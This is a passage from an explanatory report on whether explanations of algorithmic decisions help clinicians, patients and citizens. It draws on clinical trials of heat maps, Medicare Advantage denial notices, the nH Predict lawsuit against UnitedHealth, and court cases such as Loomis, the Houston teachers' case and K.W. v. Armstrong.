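A second set of US rules concerns predictive tools in electronic health records. The federal health technology office (ONC) runs a voluntary certification programme for health record software. According to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), more than 96 per cent of hospitals and 78 per cent of office-based physicians use certified products.

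ONC's 2024 rule, HTI-1, requires developers to let users review 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supply with certified software. These include the tool's purpose, its inputs, uses to avoid, how the developer checked it for fairness, how well it performed in outside tests, and how often the developer updates it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet Decision Support Interventions* (2024), from a health technology association, includes among these tools long-established scores such as APACHE IV, which estimates the risk of death in intensive care, as well as custom machine-learning models and language models.

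ONC calls the list a "model card". The requirement was still in force in January 2026, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking* (2026). But ONC's HTI-5 proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would remove the model card as part of a plan to eliminate 34 of the office's 60 certification criteria and revise seven more. Hospitals that wanted the same information would then have to negotiate with the vendor for it.

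A model card helps a hospital choose a tool, but like the ICO's process-based explanations, it is the same for every patient. Suppose a tool estimates a patient's risk of kidney injury after surgery at 22 per cent, mostly because someone entered her creatinine, a measure of kidney function, as 2.4 instead of 1.4. Her doctor could learn from the card that the model is less accurate for people over 85, but would need her inputs and some account of which ones raised the estimate to find the mistake.

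#### Whether explanations can validate a single decision

Even an explanation of one patient's result may not help a clinician decide whether to trust that result, as Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021). Their main example is the heat map, a coloured overlay that marks the parts of an image that most influenced a model's output.

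Suppose a model finds pneumonia on a chest X-ray, and a heat map highlights one area of the lung. That area may contain a cloudy patch, which would be a good reason for the diagnosis, but it may also contain the edge of the heart and a texture that comes from the X-ray machine. The map does not show which of these the model used, so the doctor has to guess. If she sees a cloudy patch, she will probably assume that the model used it. Ghassemi and her colleagues call this the interpretability gap.

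They also argue that explanation methods introduce their own errors, which usually nobody has measured. A doctor who cannot tell whether the model is right about her patient often cannot tell whether the explanation describes the model accurately either. They therefore recommend that hospitals rely on thorough testing across different groups of patients. They still think explanation methods can help developers and auditors, who can look for patterns across many cases.

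Testing measures a model's average accuracy. Knowing that a model is right about 90 per cent of patients does not tell a doctor whether it is right about hers. This objection to relying on testing supports the case for explanations only if they help her judge whether the model is right about her patient.

An explanation can give a doctor grounds to reject a result even when it can't give her grounds to accept one. DeGrave and colleagues found in 2021 that models for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays relied partly on irrelevant features, such as markers that staff had placed on the film. A doctor who saw a heat map highlight only a marker in the corner would have good reason to ignore the diagnosis, but she would learn much less from one that highlighted the lung. The kidney tool's explanation would be more useful to her, because she could check the creatinine entry against the laboratory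 report.

In 2022, Amann and colleagues examined a Danish system that listened to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. The model recognised more cases than the dispatchers did, but in a randomised trial, dispatchers who received its alerts did not recognise significantly more cases than those who did not. Amann and colleagues thought the lack of explanations might be one reason the dispatchers did not act on the alerts. They concluded that the value of an explanation depends on the setting, the user and how well the system has been validated. A tool can't help patients if staff ignore it, but an explanation that persuades staff to follow a tool will also persuade them when the tool is wrong, unless the explanation reveals the error.

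#### The JAMA experiment

Jabbour and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, published in JAMA in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, test results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be a cause.

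Participants first judged two cases without help, then six with a model's predictions. The researchers randomly chose which participants also saw heat maps. The model was a standard one in three of the six cases and deliberately biased in the other three. One biased version gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over.

| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from baseline, in percentage points |
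|---|---|---|
| No model | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model, prediction only | 75.9% | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heat map | 77.4% | +4.4 |
| Biased model, prediction only | 61.7% | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat map | 63.9% | −9.1 |

The heat maps should have helped participants spot the biased models, because they highlighted parts of the image that had nothing to do with the disease. But clinicians who saw them regained only 2.3 of the 11.3 percentage points of accuracy lost to the biased models, and this difference was not statistically significant. The confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the experiment does not rule out a moderate benefit. Even a gain of 7.2 points would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without the model.

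The participants worked online with written cases and could not examine patients or order another test. About two-thirds did not know that AI models could be systematically biased, so training might help. The result also concerns heat maps, the target of Ghassemi and her colleagues' strongest argument. A list of laboratory values might have worked better, since clinicians can check the values against the patient's record.

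#### Later trials

Later trials tested other kinds of explanation. Prinster and colleagues (2024) gave 220 physicians advice on chest X-rays, supposedly from an AI system. Some saw the relevant area marked on the patient's own image, and others saw comparable images from past patients. When the advice was correct, physicians with the marked image were right 93 per cent of the time, against 85 per cent for those with comparison images. When it was wrong, they were right only 24 and 26 per cent of the time, respectively. Marking the image made physicians more likely to follow correct advice but did not help them recognise when the advice was wrong.

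Chanda and colleagues (2025) obtained a better result in dermatology. They asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 images of moles and melanomas. Explanations that named the features dermatologists look for, and showed where they were, raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points over the model's help without explanations. This suggests that explaining a diagnosis in the specialty's own terms helps. A doctor can check whether a named feature is there by looking at the image, but with a heat map she has to guess what the model found in the highlighted area.

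In a 2025 study by Nicolson and colleagues, ten sonographers estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days without help, 15.7 days with a model's prediction, and 14.3 days with both the prediction and an explanation. The last improvement was not statistically significant. Some sonographers did worse with the explanation than without it, so an explanation can mislead some clinicians even when the average error falls.

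Hur and colleagues (2025) measured how much explanations persuade physicians. They asked 63 physicians how much blood to prepare for surgical patients, then showed them a model's advice and let them revise their answers. On average, the physicians moved 50 per cent of the way towards the advice when they saw it alone, 61 per cent when it came with a SHAP chart, and 73 per cent when it came with both the chart and a written clinical explanation. They also found the version with the written explanation the most satisfying. But following advice more closely is an improvement only if the advice is right, and the study's measure of persuasion doesn't capture whether it was.

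Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in AI, six cases with recommendations from a language model. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Those physicians scored 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the others. The trial shows that plausible errors can mislead physicians even after training in AI, but it did not compare different explanations.

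These trials suggest that an explanation in familiar clinical terms can make doctors a little more accurate when the model is usually right. None of them shows that explanations reliably protect patients when the model is wrong. This casts doubt on the assumption behind the FDA's fourth condition, that a professional who can review the basis of a recommendation will not rely on it too much. A hospital considering a tool should therefore include some wrong recommendations in its own trial and count how many its clinicians reject.

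### Telling a patient why an insurer refused cover

An insurer that refuses to pay for care has to apply a coverage rule to the patient's medical record. A prediction may help the insurer plan, but the patient needs to know which requirement she did not meet and which facts the insurer relied on. This distinction between a prediction and a reason matters most in Medicare Advantage, in which private plans provide the benefits of Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over.

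#### What a Medicare Advantage plan must decide and write

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, requires these plans to follow Medicare's coverage criteria. A plan may use internal criteria only where Medicare's are not fully established. It must consider the patient's medical history, physician's recommendations and clinical notes. A physician or other suitable professional with expertise in the relevant field must review the case before the plan refuses care as medically unnecessary.

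In February 2024, CMS told plans how this rule applies to algorithms. A plan may use software to predict how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, but it may not end her cover on the basis of that prediction alone. It must first reassess her condition against the coverage criteria. The rule requires a reason for ending cover that would hold without the prediction, but it does not require the software to be interpretable.

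A patient can receive three different notices, depending on what the plan refuses and whether she appeals.

| Notice | When the patient gets it | What it explains |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Denial Notice | When the plan refuses a request for care or payment | Specific and detailed reasons, with the coverage rule or plan policy |
| Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage | At least two days before cover ends for services such as a stay in a nursing facility | The date cover ends and how to appeal, but not the specific reasons |
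| Detailed Explanation of Non-Coverage | After she appeals the end of those services | The facts, the coverage rule and how she fails to meet it |

For the first notice, CMS's *Integrated Denial Notice Form Instructions* require an explanation of why the plan denied the service and a description of the rule it applied. The requirements for the last notice are stricter. Under CMS's *Detailed Explanation of Non-Coverage Instructions*, a plan must describe how the patient does not meet Medicare's guidelines, and do the same for any policy of its own that it used. CMS also provides a template with a space for the facts behind the decision and a telephone number for requesting copies of the rules and documents.

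This is considerably more than a US lender has to write. Regulation B lets a lender give "length of residence" as a reason without explaining how it counted, but a Medicare plan has to connect the patient's facts to the rule. The weakness is that patients get the detailed explanation only if they request a fast review of the decision to end services, according to CMS's *FFS & MA NOMNC/DENC*. A lender may also wait to be asked for its reasons, but the applicant can ask without disputing the decision, whereas a patient in a nursing facility has to start an appeal before she is entitled to learn why her cover is ending.

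An independent Quality Improvement Organization (QIO) hears the appeal. Once the QIO tells the plan about the appeal, the plan must deliver the detailed notice by the close of business that day, according to CMS's *Form Instructions for the Detailed Explanation of Non-Coverage (DENC)*. The plan then has to prove that ending the cover is correct. These rules help patients who appeal, but not those who see no reasons in the first notice and assume they have no case.

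#### State rules on the reviewer

Several states have adopted rules on who or what may refuse care. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a physician or other licensed professional competent in the clinical issues to refuse, delay or change care because it is not medically necessary. An insurer may use AI in its review, but the tool must draw on the individual patient's clinical circumstances, not solely on data about groups. A written refusal must clearly explain the reasons, the criteria the insurer used and the clinical grounds.

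Texas lawmakers went further in 2025 and prohibited insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make any part of an adverse decision. Since July 2026, Arizona has required the medical director who refuses a claim to review it individually and not rely solely on a recommendation from another source.

These laws make a particular person responsible, but a signature does not show how carefully that person considered the case. A physician who approves a tool's refusal in ten seconds might appear to comply. State rules also give Medicare Advantage members little protection, because Congress made federal standards for these plans override state law, except on licensing and solvency. A Californian insured through her employer may therefore have rights that her mother, in a Medicare Advantage plan, does not.

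#### The lawsuit over nH Predict

The best-known dispute about algorithms and refused care concerns nH Predict, a tool made by naviHealth, which manages care after hospital stays. UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, started using naviHealth's services for its Medicare Advantage plans in July 2019 and bought the company in 2020.

The families of two patients sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, describes the lead plaintiff, Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who broke his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family disagreed with the decision and paid for nearly a year of care themselves until he died.

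##### Two accounts of what the tool does

The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of physicians. They say that the tool estimates how much care a patient needs by comparing her with similar past patients, and that the company made employees follow the estimate under threat of dismissal. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, cites reports of internal documents that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the days the tool projected.

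UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives a different account. nH Predict estimates a patient's length of stay, likely functional gains, therapy needs and risk of returning to hospital, and shows where similar patients went afterwards. About 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other professionals, use it to plan discharges and to help set dates for reviewing whether a patient still qualifies. Coordinators can approve care but cannot refuse it, so they send doubtful cases to one of about 122 physicians, called medical directors, who apply Medicare's criteria and do not rely on nH Predict.

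Even on UnitedHealth's account, the tool can influence who loses cover and when. Suppose two patients are recovering at the same rate, but the tool predicts 14 days for one and 24 for the other. If coordinators schedule reviews around those dates, a physician will consider ending the first patient's cover ten days earlier. The physician may apply the criteria correctly to both patients without seeing a prediction. The reason stated in a denial notice could then be true, but the notice would not reveal the tool's influence on the timing of the review.

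The lawsuit is also the source of a widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90 per cent error rate. According to Potter, the complaint bases this on the share of appealed refusals that were reversed, but only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. If UnitedHealth refused 10,000 patients, those figures would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be much lower, but the figures don't show that the other 9,980 refusals were correct.

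##### What the court has allowed

In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), issued that February, Judge John Tunheim had to decide whether the case could proceed. Patients normally have to complete a four-level appeals process before they can sue over Medicare benefits, and none of the plaintiffs had. They alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new refusal whenever a patient won an appeal, and paid any claim that got close to the final level. Tunheim had to treat these allegations as true at that stage, and he waived the requirement because the alleged practices would almost always keep patients from finishing the process.

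He then dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrode them, leaving the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's policy documents say that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about care, so the court can examine whether the company kept that promise without deciding whether Medicare should have covered anyone's treatment.

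This makes the case narrower than its publicity suggests. The plaintiffs could win by proving that software made decisions UnitedHealth had promised physicians would make, even if every refusal was medically correct, but showing that many refusals were wrong might not be enough if physicians made them. The plaintiffs also allege that UnitedHealth broke a promise to give accurate written reasons. The company replies that they have not identified a specific clause, though it acknowledges that its policies promise a written explanation when it refuses cover. This second promise is more relevant to explanation, but the court's orders have mostly concerned who made the decisions.

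UnitedHealth tried to limit the early exchange of evidence to whether it had used nH Predict in place of physicians for the named plaintiffs. The court refused in September 2025 (*Order on Motion to Amend Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2025). A more important ruling followed on 9 March 2026, when Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents about how the tool works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The company must also hand over records of its internal AI review board and documents on how it evaluated and paid the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about care.

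Elkins did not make UnitedHealth disclose the tool's data, rules, source code or underlying medical guidelines, because she was not persuaded that they were relevant to the contract claims. The plaintiffs can therefore learn what the tool was for, but they cannot rerun it on Gene Lokken's details. That limit is probably reasonable for these claims. Source code could show how nH Predict arrived at a number of days, but not whether a physician felt free to ignore that number, for which staff targets and review records are better evidence. Elkins also cited a Senate investigation from October 2024, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after hospital stays more than doubled after it started using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but it is not enough to distinguish the tool's effect from that of naviHealth's other practices.

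In the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs also say that members overpaid for insurance because they did not get the claims review they were promised. UnitedHealth wants to answer with the filed-rate doctrine, which restricts lawsuits over prices that a regulator has approved. Elkins allowed it to add that defence on 1 September 2026, according to the court's *Minute Entry* (2026).

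The court has not yet decided whether nH Predict made any of the refusals. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued on 21 May, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask to represent all affected members, and scheduled the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. In September, Elkins moved the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to 14 October and told the parties to propose new dates for other steps, so the trial could come later. Humana, another naviHealth customer, faces a similar case. In August 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky dismissed part of that case in its *Memorandum Opinion & Order* and allowed the rest to continue.

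#### One refusal worked through

Suppose an 81-year-old man with a Medicare Advantage plan breaks his hip, has surgery and moves to a skilled nursing facility. A tool compares him with similar patients and predicts that he will go home after 17 days. His care coordinator therefore schedules a review for day 14.

The prediction is not a reason to end his cover. Under Medicare's rule for these facilities, which UnitedHealth quotes in its memorandum, a patient must need skilled nursing or rehabilitation "on a daily basis" that "as a practical matter" he can get only as an inpatient there. Medicare generally treats therapy as daily if the patient needs it at least five days a week. The coordinator collects his records and thinks he may no longer qualify. She can't refuse cover herself, so she refers the case to a physician, who on day 15 compares the records with the rule.

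| Question under the rule | What the record shows | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does he need skilled nursing every day? | His wound has healed, he takes all his medicines by mouth, and nobody has ordered other nursing treatment. | No |
| Does he need skilled therapy at least five days a week? | On day 14 his therapist wrote that he now needs it three days a week. | No |
| Can he get the therapy only as an inpatient? | He walks 200 feet with a walker and climbs 12 stairs without physical help. His daughter lives with him, and a therapist can visit from day 18. | No |

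The physician decides that cover will end on day 17. The plan delivers the short notice on day 15, and the man appeals the next morning. The plan then has until the end of the day to send the detailed explanation. Using the headings of CMS's template, it could write this:

| Heading | Text of the notice |
|---|---|
| The facts we used | On 14 March your physical therapist wrote that you now need therapy three days a week. She recorded that you walked 200 feet with a walker and climbed 12 stairs without physical help. Your wound has healed and you take all your medicines by mouth. You told us that your daughter lives with you. |
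| Why Medicare no longer covers your stay | Medicare covers a stay here only if you need skilled nursing or therapy every day and can, in practice, get it only as an inpatient. Therapy counts as daily if you need it at least five days a week. You need it three days a week, and a therapist can treat you at home. You do not currently need skilled nursing care. |
| Plan policy we used | None. We used only Medicare's rules. |

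With this notice, the man can check each step. If his surgeon has ordered therapy five days a week, he can send the order to the QIO, and the plan's main reason may no longer hold. If the stairs entry belongs to his roommate, he can ask for a correction. If his daughter has moved out, that weakens the claim that he could manage at home, but that alone would not restore his cover. He would still not need skilled care every day, which is why the notice puts the frequency of therapy first.

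Now suppose the plan had written, "Patients with your condition usually go home after 17 days, and you have reached your expected level of recovery." This might describe the prediction accurately, but it gives him nothing to dispute except the statistics, and it cites no coverage rule. Medicare's rules don't make potential for recovery the deciding factor, and someone who needs skilled care to avoid getting worse can still qualify. A SHAP chart of the factors that reduced his predicted stay would have the same defect, because it could show that his age and type of fracture affected the prediction but not that he no longer needed daily care.

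Even if every sentence in the good notice is true of the patient and the refusal is correct, the notice may not describe how the plan reached its decision. The physician might have seen the prediction of 17 days, decided to end cover on that date and then looked through the record for supporting facts.

Since the plan cannot rerun a physician's decision as a lender reruns a model, it can have other physicians review a random sample of the same files without seeing the predictions or the original decisions. If the reviewers would often have continued cover for longer, and the original end dates cluster around the predicted ones, the predictions are probably influencing the refusals. The plan should then keep the predictions out of the medical directors' files and check whether staff targets are pressuring the directors to match them.

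## Giving reasons in courts and public agencies

A Medicare plan must tie each refusal to a coverage rule because it cannot choose the rule itself. Judges and public officials are in the same position in almost everything they decide. A lender can mostly choose its own criteria, and it must tell a refused applicant truthfully which ones counted. An agency applies criteria that lawmakers chose, so a true account of what led to its decision doesn't show whether the law allowed it.

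*Impact of Legal Requirements on Explainability in Machine Learning* (Bibal, Lognoul and colleagues, 2020) compares the duties of private and public decision-makers in European law. The private duties all concern the model. Depending on the law, a company must disclose the main features behind an output, all the features, how they combined, or the whole model. A public agency must instead state all the factual and legal grounds for its decision, and a judge must also answer the parties' arguments. These reasons help the person affected decide what to do and allow a court to check whether the decision was lawful.

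Machine learning does not supply legal reasons for a decision, because its algorithms do not work directly with legal grounds or arguments. A model might learn that people who miss appointments rarely qualify for a benefit, even though the law on that benefit never mentions appointments.

### One benefit decision written both ways

A justification is an account of why a decision was right under the rules that govern it, rather than of what led to it.

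Suppose a city pays for home care. Residents get 20 hours a week if they need physical help to wash or dress on most days, and 10 hours if they need only reminders. An assessor visits each resident and fills in a form, a tool converts the entries into a need score, and an officer decides. This year the city cuts one man's care from 20 hours to 10, although his daughter has told the officer that he sometimes cannot fasten his buttons.

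| | Text of the letter |
|---|---|
| Explanation | Your need score fell from 68 to 54. The new entry for dressing lowered it by 9 points and the new entry for washing by 5. People who score below 60 get 10 hours. |
| Justification | You can have 20 hours only if you need physical help to wash or dress on most days. On 3 May our assessor watched you dress and recorded that you needed reminders but no physical help. You told her that the same is true of washing. Your daughter says that you cannot fasten buttons on bad days. We accept this, but her diary shows six such days in three months. You therefore qualify for 10 hours. |

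The letters help him find different mistakes. The first shows him which entries to check, but not why 60 points should separate people who need physical help from people who don't. The second lets him object that the six days were all in April, when his daughter started the diary, or that the city has misread its own rule.

Like the physician in the Medicare example, the officer might have accepted the score first and looked for evidence afterwards. A city that uses such a tool should therefore send the justification and disclose how the score affected the decision.

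Some researchers want software to produce the justification. Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, favour systems that represent a legal decision as a contest between arguments. One method turns a past case into three rules, one for each side and one that determines which side wins. In the home-care case, the buttons support 20 hours, the assessor's visit supports 10, and the words "on most days" decide between them. This answers the daughter's question, which a list of factor contributions cannot do. But someone must first put the cases into this form, which Prajescu and Confalonieri acknowledge is hard. Researchers have also yet to test the approach properly in courts.

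### What reasons are for

Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, ask why the law demands reasons at all. They find four purposes:

- Better decisions: someone who has to write reasons works more slowly and carefully, and may avoid a decision that would be hard to defend.
- Due process: a person who knows the reasons can argue against them, judge whether an appeal is worth the trouble, and give a court a record to review.
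- Human agency: giving reasons treats the person as someone who deserves an answer, even when no appeal is possible. It also respects the official as someone who acts for reasons.
- Authority: people accept decisions more readily when they come with reasons, and the reasons guide later decisions.

They then ask whether automatically generated explanations could serve these purposes for the people affected. On the first purpose, they answer that requiring somebody to explain a model's output does not make the model more careful. On due process, they argue that tools such as SHAP provide only a clue, which an expert has to interpret, and that whoever supplies the explanation may have reasons to mislead. They also doubt that a machine can acknowledge anyone's humanity, but leave that question to philosophers.

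The exception is authority, which automatic explanations can serve very well. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues see this as a danger, citing research in which people were more willing to comply with a computer's request when it came with an empty justification. If an explanation persuades someone to accept a wrong decision, they would have been better off without the explanation.

The due-process part of the argument seems overstated, since a clue is sometimes enough. For example, a woman who learns that the entry for dressing lowered her score can check that entry without understanding how the tool works. The point about better decisions is stronger, but it assumes that a machine has replaced the official. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues accept that explanations might influence the people around a model, but think the effect is probably small.

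In many public systems an official still has to adopt the decision, and the effect of requiring reasons depends on when he must commit to them. If the home-care tool generates the letter and the official only signs it, the letter cannot have improved the decision. If he sees the score and then has to write his own reasons, he may find that he can't and change his mind, or he may look only for evidence that fits the score. The objection fails if he must record the facts, the rule and a provisional answer before he sees the score, and explain any change he makes afterwards, because the duty to give reasons then affects him as it would without the tool. This procedure is slower, so an agency that bought the tool to save time may not want it.

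The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a warning about the weaker arrangements. The tax authorities used a risk model to detect fraud. According to Prajescu and Confalonieri, the model was twice as likely to flag people with dual nationality, and the authorities penalised the families it flagged and demanded their benefits back. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, describes authorities that relied on the results because the "computer said so".

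### The case for "justifiable AI"

Górski applies a standard from the courts to credit scoring, and argues mainly that technical explanations are the wrong thing to give people. Developers created explanation methods to find faults in their models and improve them. A refused borrower needs knowledge she can act on, which a list of weights or a statement that the bank used AI does not provide. A bank that supplies only these complies with the law in form but not in substance, which Górski calls a "regulatory fiction". The bank should instead give a justification that states the facts, cites the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and argues from them to the decision.

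Górski relies on a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how someone reached a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is what supports it. People expect a judge to set out the facts and the law that support her decision, whatever passed through her mind as she considered the case. They don't ask her to describe the brain activity that produced it.

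A second analogy concerns expert witnesses. A Polish court may consult an expert but does not have to follow the opinion, and it cannot justify its judgment just by reporting that the expert has decided. Górski thinks a bank that uses an outside credit score should have to meet the same standard. The analogy fits a public agency even better. An officer who explains a decision only by writing "you scored 54" does what the court may not do. Górski reports that Berlin's data protection authority was the first to require a justification for automated decisions.

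Górski would leave the model closed and concentrate on how it fits into the decision procedure. The weakness of this approach is that a justification nobody has checked against the model can hide the real reason for the decision. Suppose a bank's model rejects a woman's application mainly because of her postcode. An employee reads her file, sees that her debts are high for her income, and writes a sound argument for refusing her on that basis. Everything in the argument is true, but the model would have rejected her even with half the debt. She might spend two years paying off the debt for nothing, and nobody would question the use of postcodes.

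Górski accepts that judges also have motives, such as bias or intuition, that do not appear in their judgments. People tolerate this because they cannot rerun a judge's decision. Since they can rerun a model, they need not accept the same weakness from a bank or an agency that uses one. The bank or agency should owe a justification that gives all the main grounds for the decision and only grounds that really counted in it. Regulation B already requires US lenders to give all the main grounds, but it does not require them to justify the decision.

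### Secrecy, complexity and missing reasons

People who call a public scoring system a black box may be objecting to secrecy, complexity or a lack of reasons. The system is secret if someone refuses to disclose how it works. It is complex if the people affected could not follow or check the calculation even after disclosure. It lacks reasons if nobody has written down why this person got this result. An agency can end secrecy by publishing the method, and can reduce complexity by choosing a simpler model or paying for expert help, but neither step produces written reasons for a person's result.

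#### State v. Loomis

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) is the best-known case about a secret score. Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a police officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. The judge ordered a background report, which included a COMPAS assessment.

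COMPAS used the defendant's criminal file and an interview with him to compute three risk scores from 1 to 10, for reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and violence. All three were high. They placed him in a high-risk group but did not estimate his own probability of reoffending.

Loomis received his COMPAS scores as a bar chart, with 21 questions and the recorded answers, including that police had arrested him 12 times. He could dispute an answer but could not find out how much it affected his scores, because the developer, Northpointe, treated the weights as a trade secret. Loomis thought COMPAS counted gender as a risk factor. The state's lawyers thought it only compared each offender with others of the same gender, but they could not settle the question either. No one had finished checking the tool's accuracy on people in Wisconsin.

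At sentencing, the judge told Loomis that the COMPAS risk assessment had rated him a high risk to the community. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the assessment. The two sentences totaled eleven years, six in confinement and five under supervision. When Loomis challenged the use of COMPAS, the judge replied that without it the sentence "would have been exactly the same".

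The Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence but limited the use of COMPAS. Judges may consider a score, but they may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or make it the deciding factor in whether the person can safely stay in the community. They must explain other factors that independently support the sentence. Any report containing a score must carry written warnings, for example that the weights are secret and that some studies question how the tool classifies minority offenders. According to Górski, the US Supreme Court declined to review the case in 2017.

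The higher court tolerated the secrecy because the sentencing judge had to give his own reasons. The principle is sensible, but Loomis's sentencing was a poor example of it. The judge cited the score as a reason when he passed sentence and did not say it had made no difference until Loomis objected. The higher court accepted this and concluded that he had given the score little or no weight, but it had no way to find out what he would have done without the score.

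In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges who use a tool to assess its relevance, strengths and weaknesses on the record. This would at least commit them to an assessment before anyone appeals. She also thought her court had understood too little about COMPAS. The justices repeatedly asked both sides how it works and got few answers, yet they had turned down a request from its developer, Northpointe, to file a brief.

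#### The Houston teachers' case

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas was less tolerant of secrecy. The case concerned EVAAS, software the Houston school district had used since 2011 to rate teachers. EVAAS compares the average growth in a teacher's students' test scores with the statewide average, then divides the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. Teachers who scored below −2 got the lowest of five ratings, and the district aimed to keep no more than 15 per cent of those it rated ineffective.

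Suppose a teacher's students fall 3 points short of average growth, and her result is that shortfall divided by its standard error. If the standard error is 1.4, her result is about −2.1 and she gets the lowest rating. If it is 1.6, her result is about −1.9 and she gets the next rating up. She would need the standard error to check her rating, but the district admitted that teachers could not calculate it.

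Teachers received general descriptions of the method and a list of the students linked to them, with the share of each student's instruction that the district attributed to them. They did not get the equations, the computer code or the scores of all the other students in the comparison. The vendor, SAS, kept the code secret even from the district, which never audited the results. The teachers' expert had far more access than any teacher and still could not reproduce the scores. The district would not promptly correct even known mistakes. It would have had to pay for a new analysis of the entire district, which might have changed other teachers' scores.

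Judge Stephen Smith refused to dismiss the teachers' claim that the district's use of secretly calculated scores violated their right to procedural due process, meaning a fair chance to contest the loss of their jobs. He compared them with two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests and could not have the samples retested because the samples no longer existed. SAS could keep its scoring method secret, but the district could not then use the scores to dismiss people. Smith rejected the teachers' other claims, including that the ratings were irrational, because the Constitution allows governments to use imprecise tools.

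Education Week (2017) reported that the ruling was not a final judgment and that the parties settled the case in October 2017. The American Federation of Teachers, the national union, said the settlement in practice ended dismissals based on these scores because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

Even with the code published, a teacher would have needed a statistician and data on thousands of students to reproduce her score, because each score depends on many others. Reproducing it would not have told her what was wrong with her teaching. Smith treated that as a separate question. For due process, he asked only whether a teacher could verify that the software had calculated her score correctly.

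#### K.W. v. Armstrong

Idaho's Medicaid programme, which provides public health insurance, pays for home care for adults with developmental disabilities. An assessor records each person's needs on a form of about six pages, and the state's budget tool converts the entries into a yearly spending limit. The calculation is mostly addition and subtraction. For one woman, it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation and continued through the other entries.

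When Idaho reduced people's budgets in 2011, several recipients sued. The state then asked the court to approve a notice that gave the new amount and enclosed the completed form and the full calculation. The state argued that recipients could compare these with the previous year's papers to see what had changed.

In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2012), the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho rejected the notice. Judge Lynn Winmill had tried the comparison himself for a plaintiff known as K.S., whose budget had fallen by $8,668.41 to $34,218.66, and could not find the reason. Her needs did not appear to have changed, though the layout of the form had. He could not tell from the papers whether the state had changed what it paid for nursing, transport and other items.

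K.S. had received more information than Loomis or the Houston teachers, including the inputs, the amounts attached to them and the total. But the calculation showed only how the state had built her new budget from a standard starting amount. It did not compare that budget with her previous one, which is the natural comparison because someone whose benefit falls wants to know why it is lower than last year.

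Winmill required Idaho to add short accounts of what had changed in the person's circumstances and of any changes to the system that affected her. Idaho objected that it would need two more analysts, at $131,600 a year, and perhaps a new database costing millions. A former assessor thought that listing and explaining the changes in a person's needs would take 30 minutes or less. Winmill found the state's estimate exaggerated, since a sentence such as "your guardian reported that you can now do laundry with supervision" might be enough to explain one change.

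The judge rejected a second notice in 2014 because it listed factors that might have affected a budget without saying which ones had, according to The Spokesman-Review's *On Medicaid cuts* (2014). The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld his order in 2015. The court held that an agency must give its reasons in enough detail for the person to prepare a response, Courthouse News Service reported.

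Better notices would not have repaired the tool, because even a faithful explanation of K.S.'s budget would have described an unreliable calculation. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the state's analysts began with 3,512 past records, but errors and gaps left only 733 that their software could use. By the state's own estimates, the tool set inadequate budgets for 10 to 15 per cent of people. While staff still reconsidered budgets by hand, they raised 62 per cent of those they reviewed.

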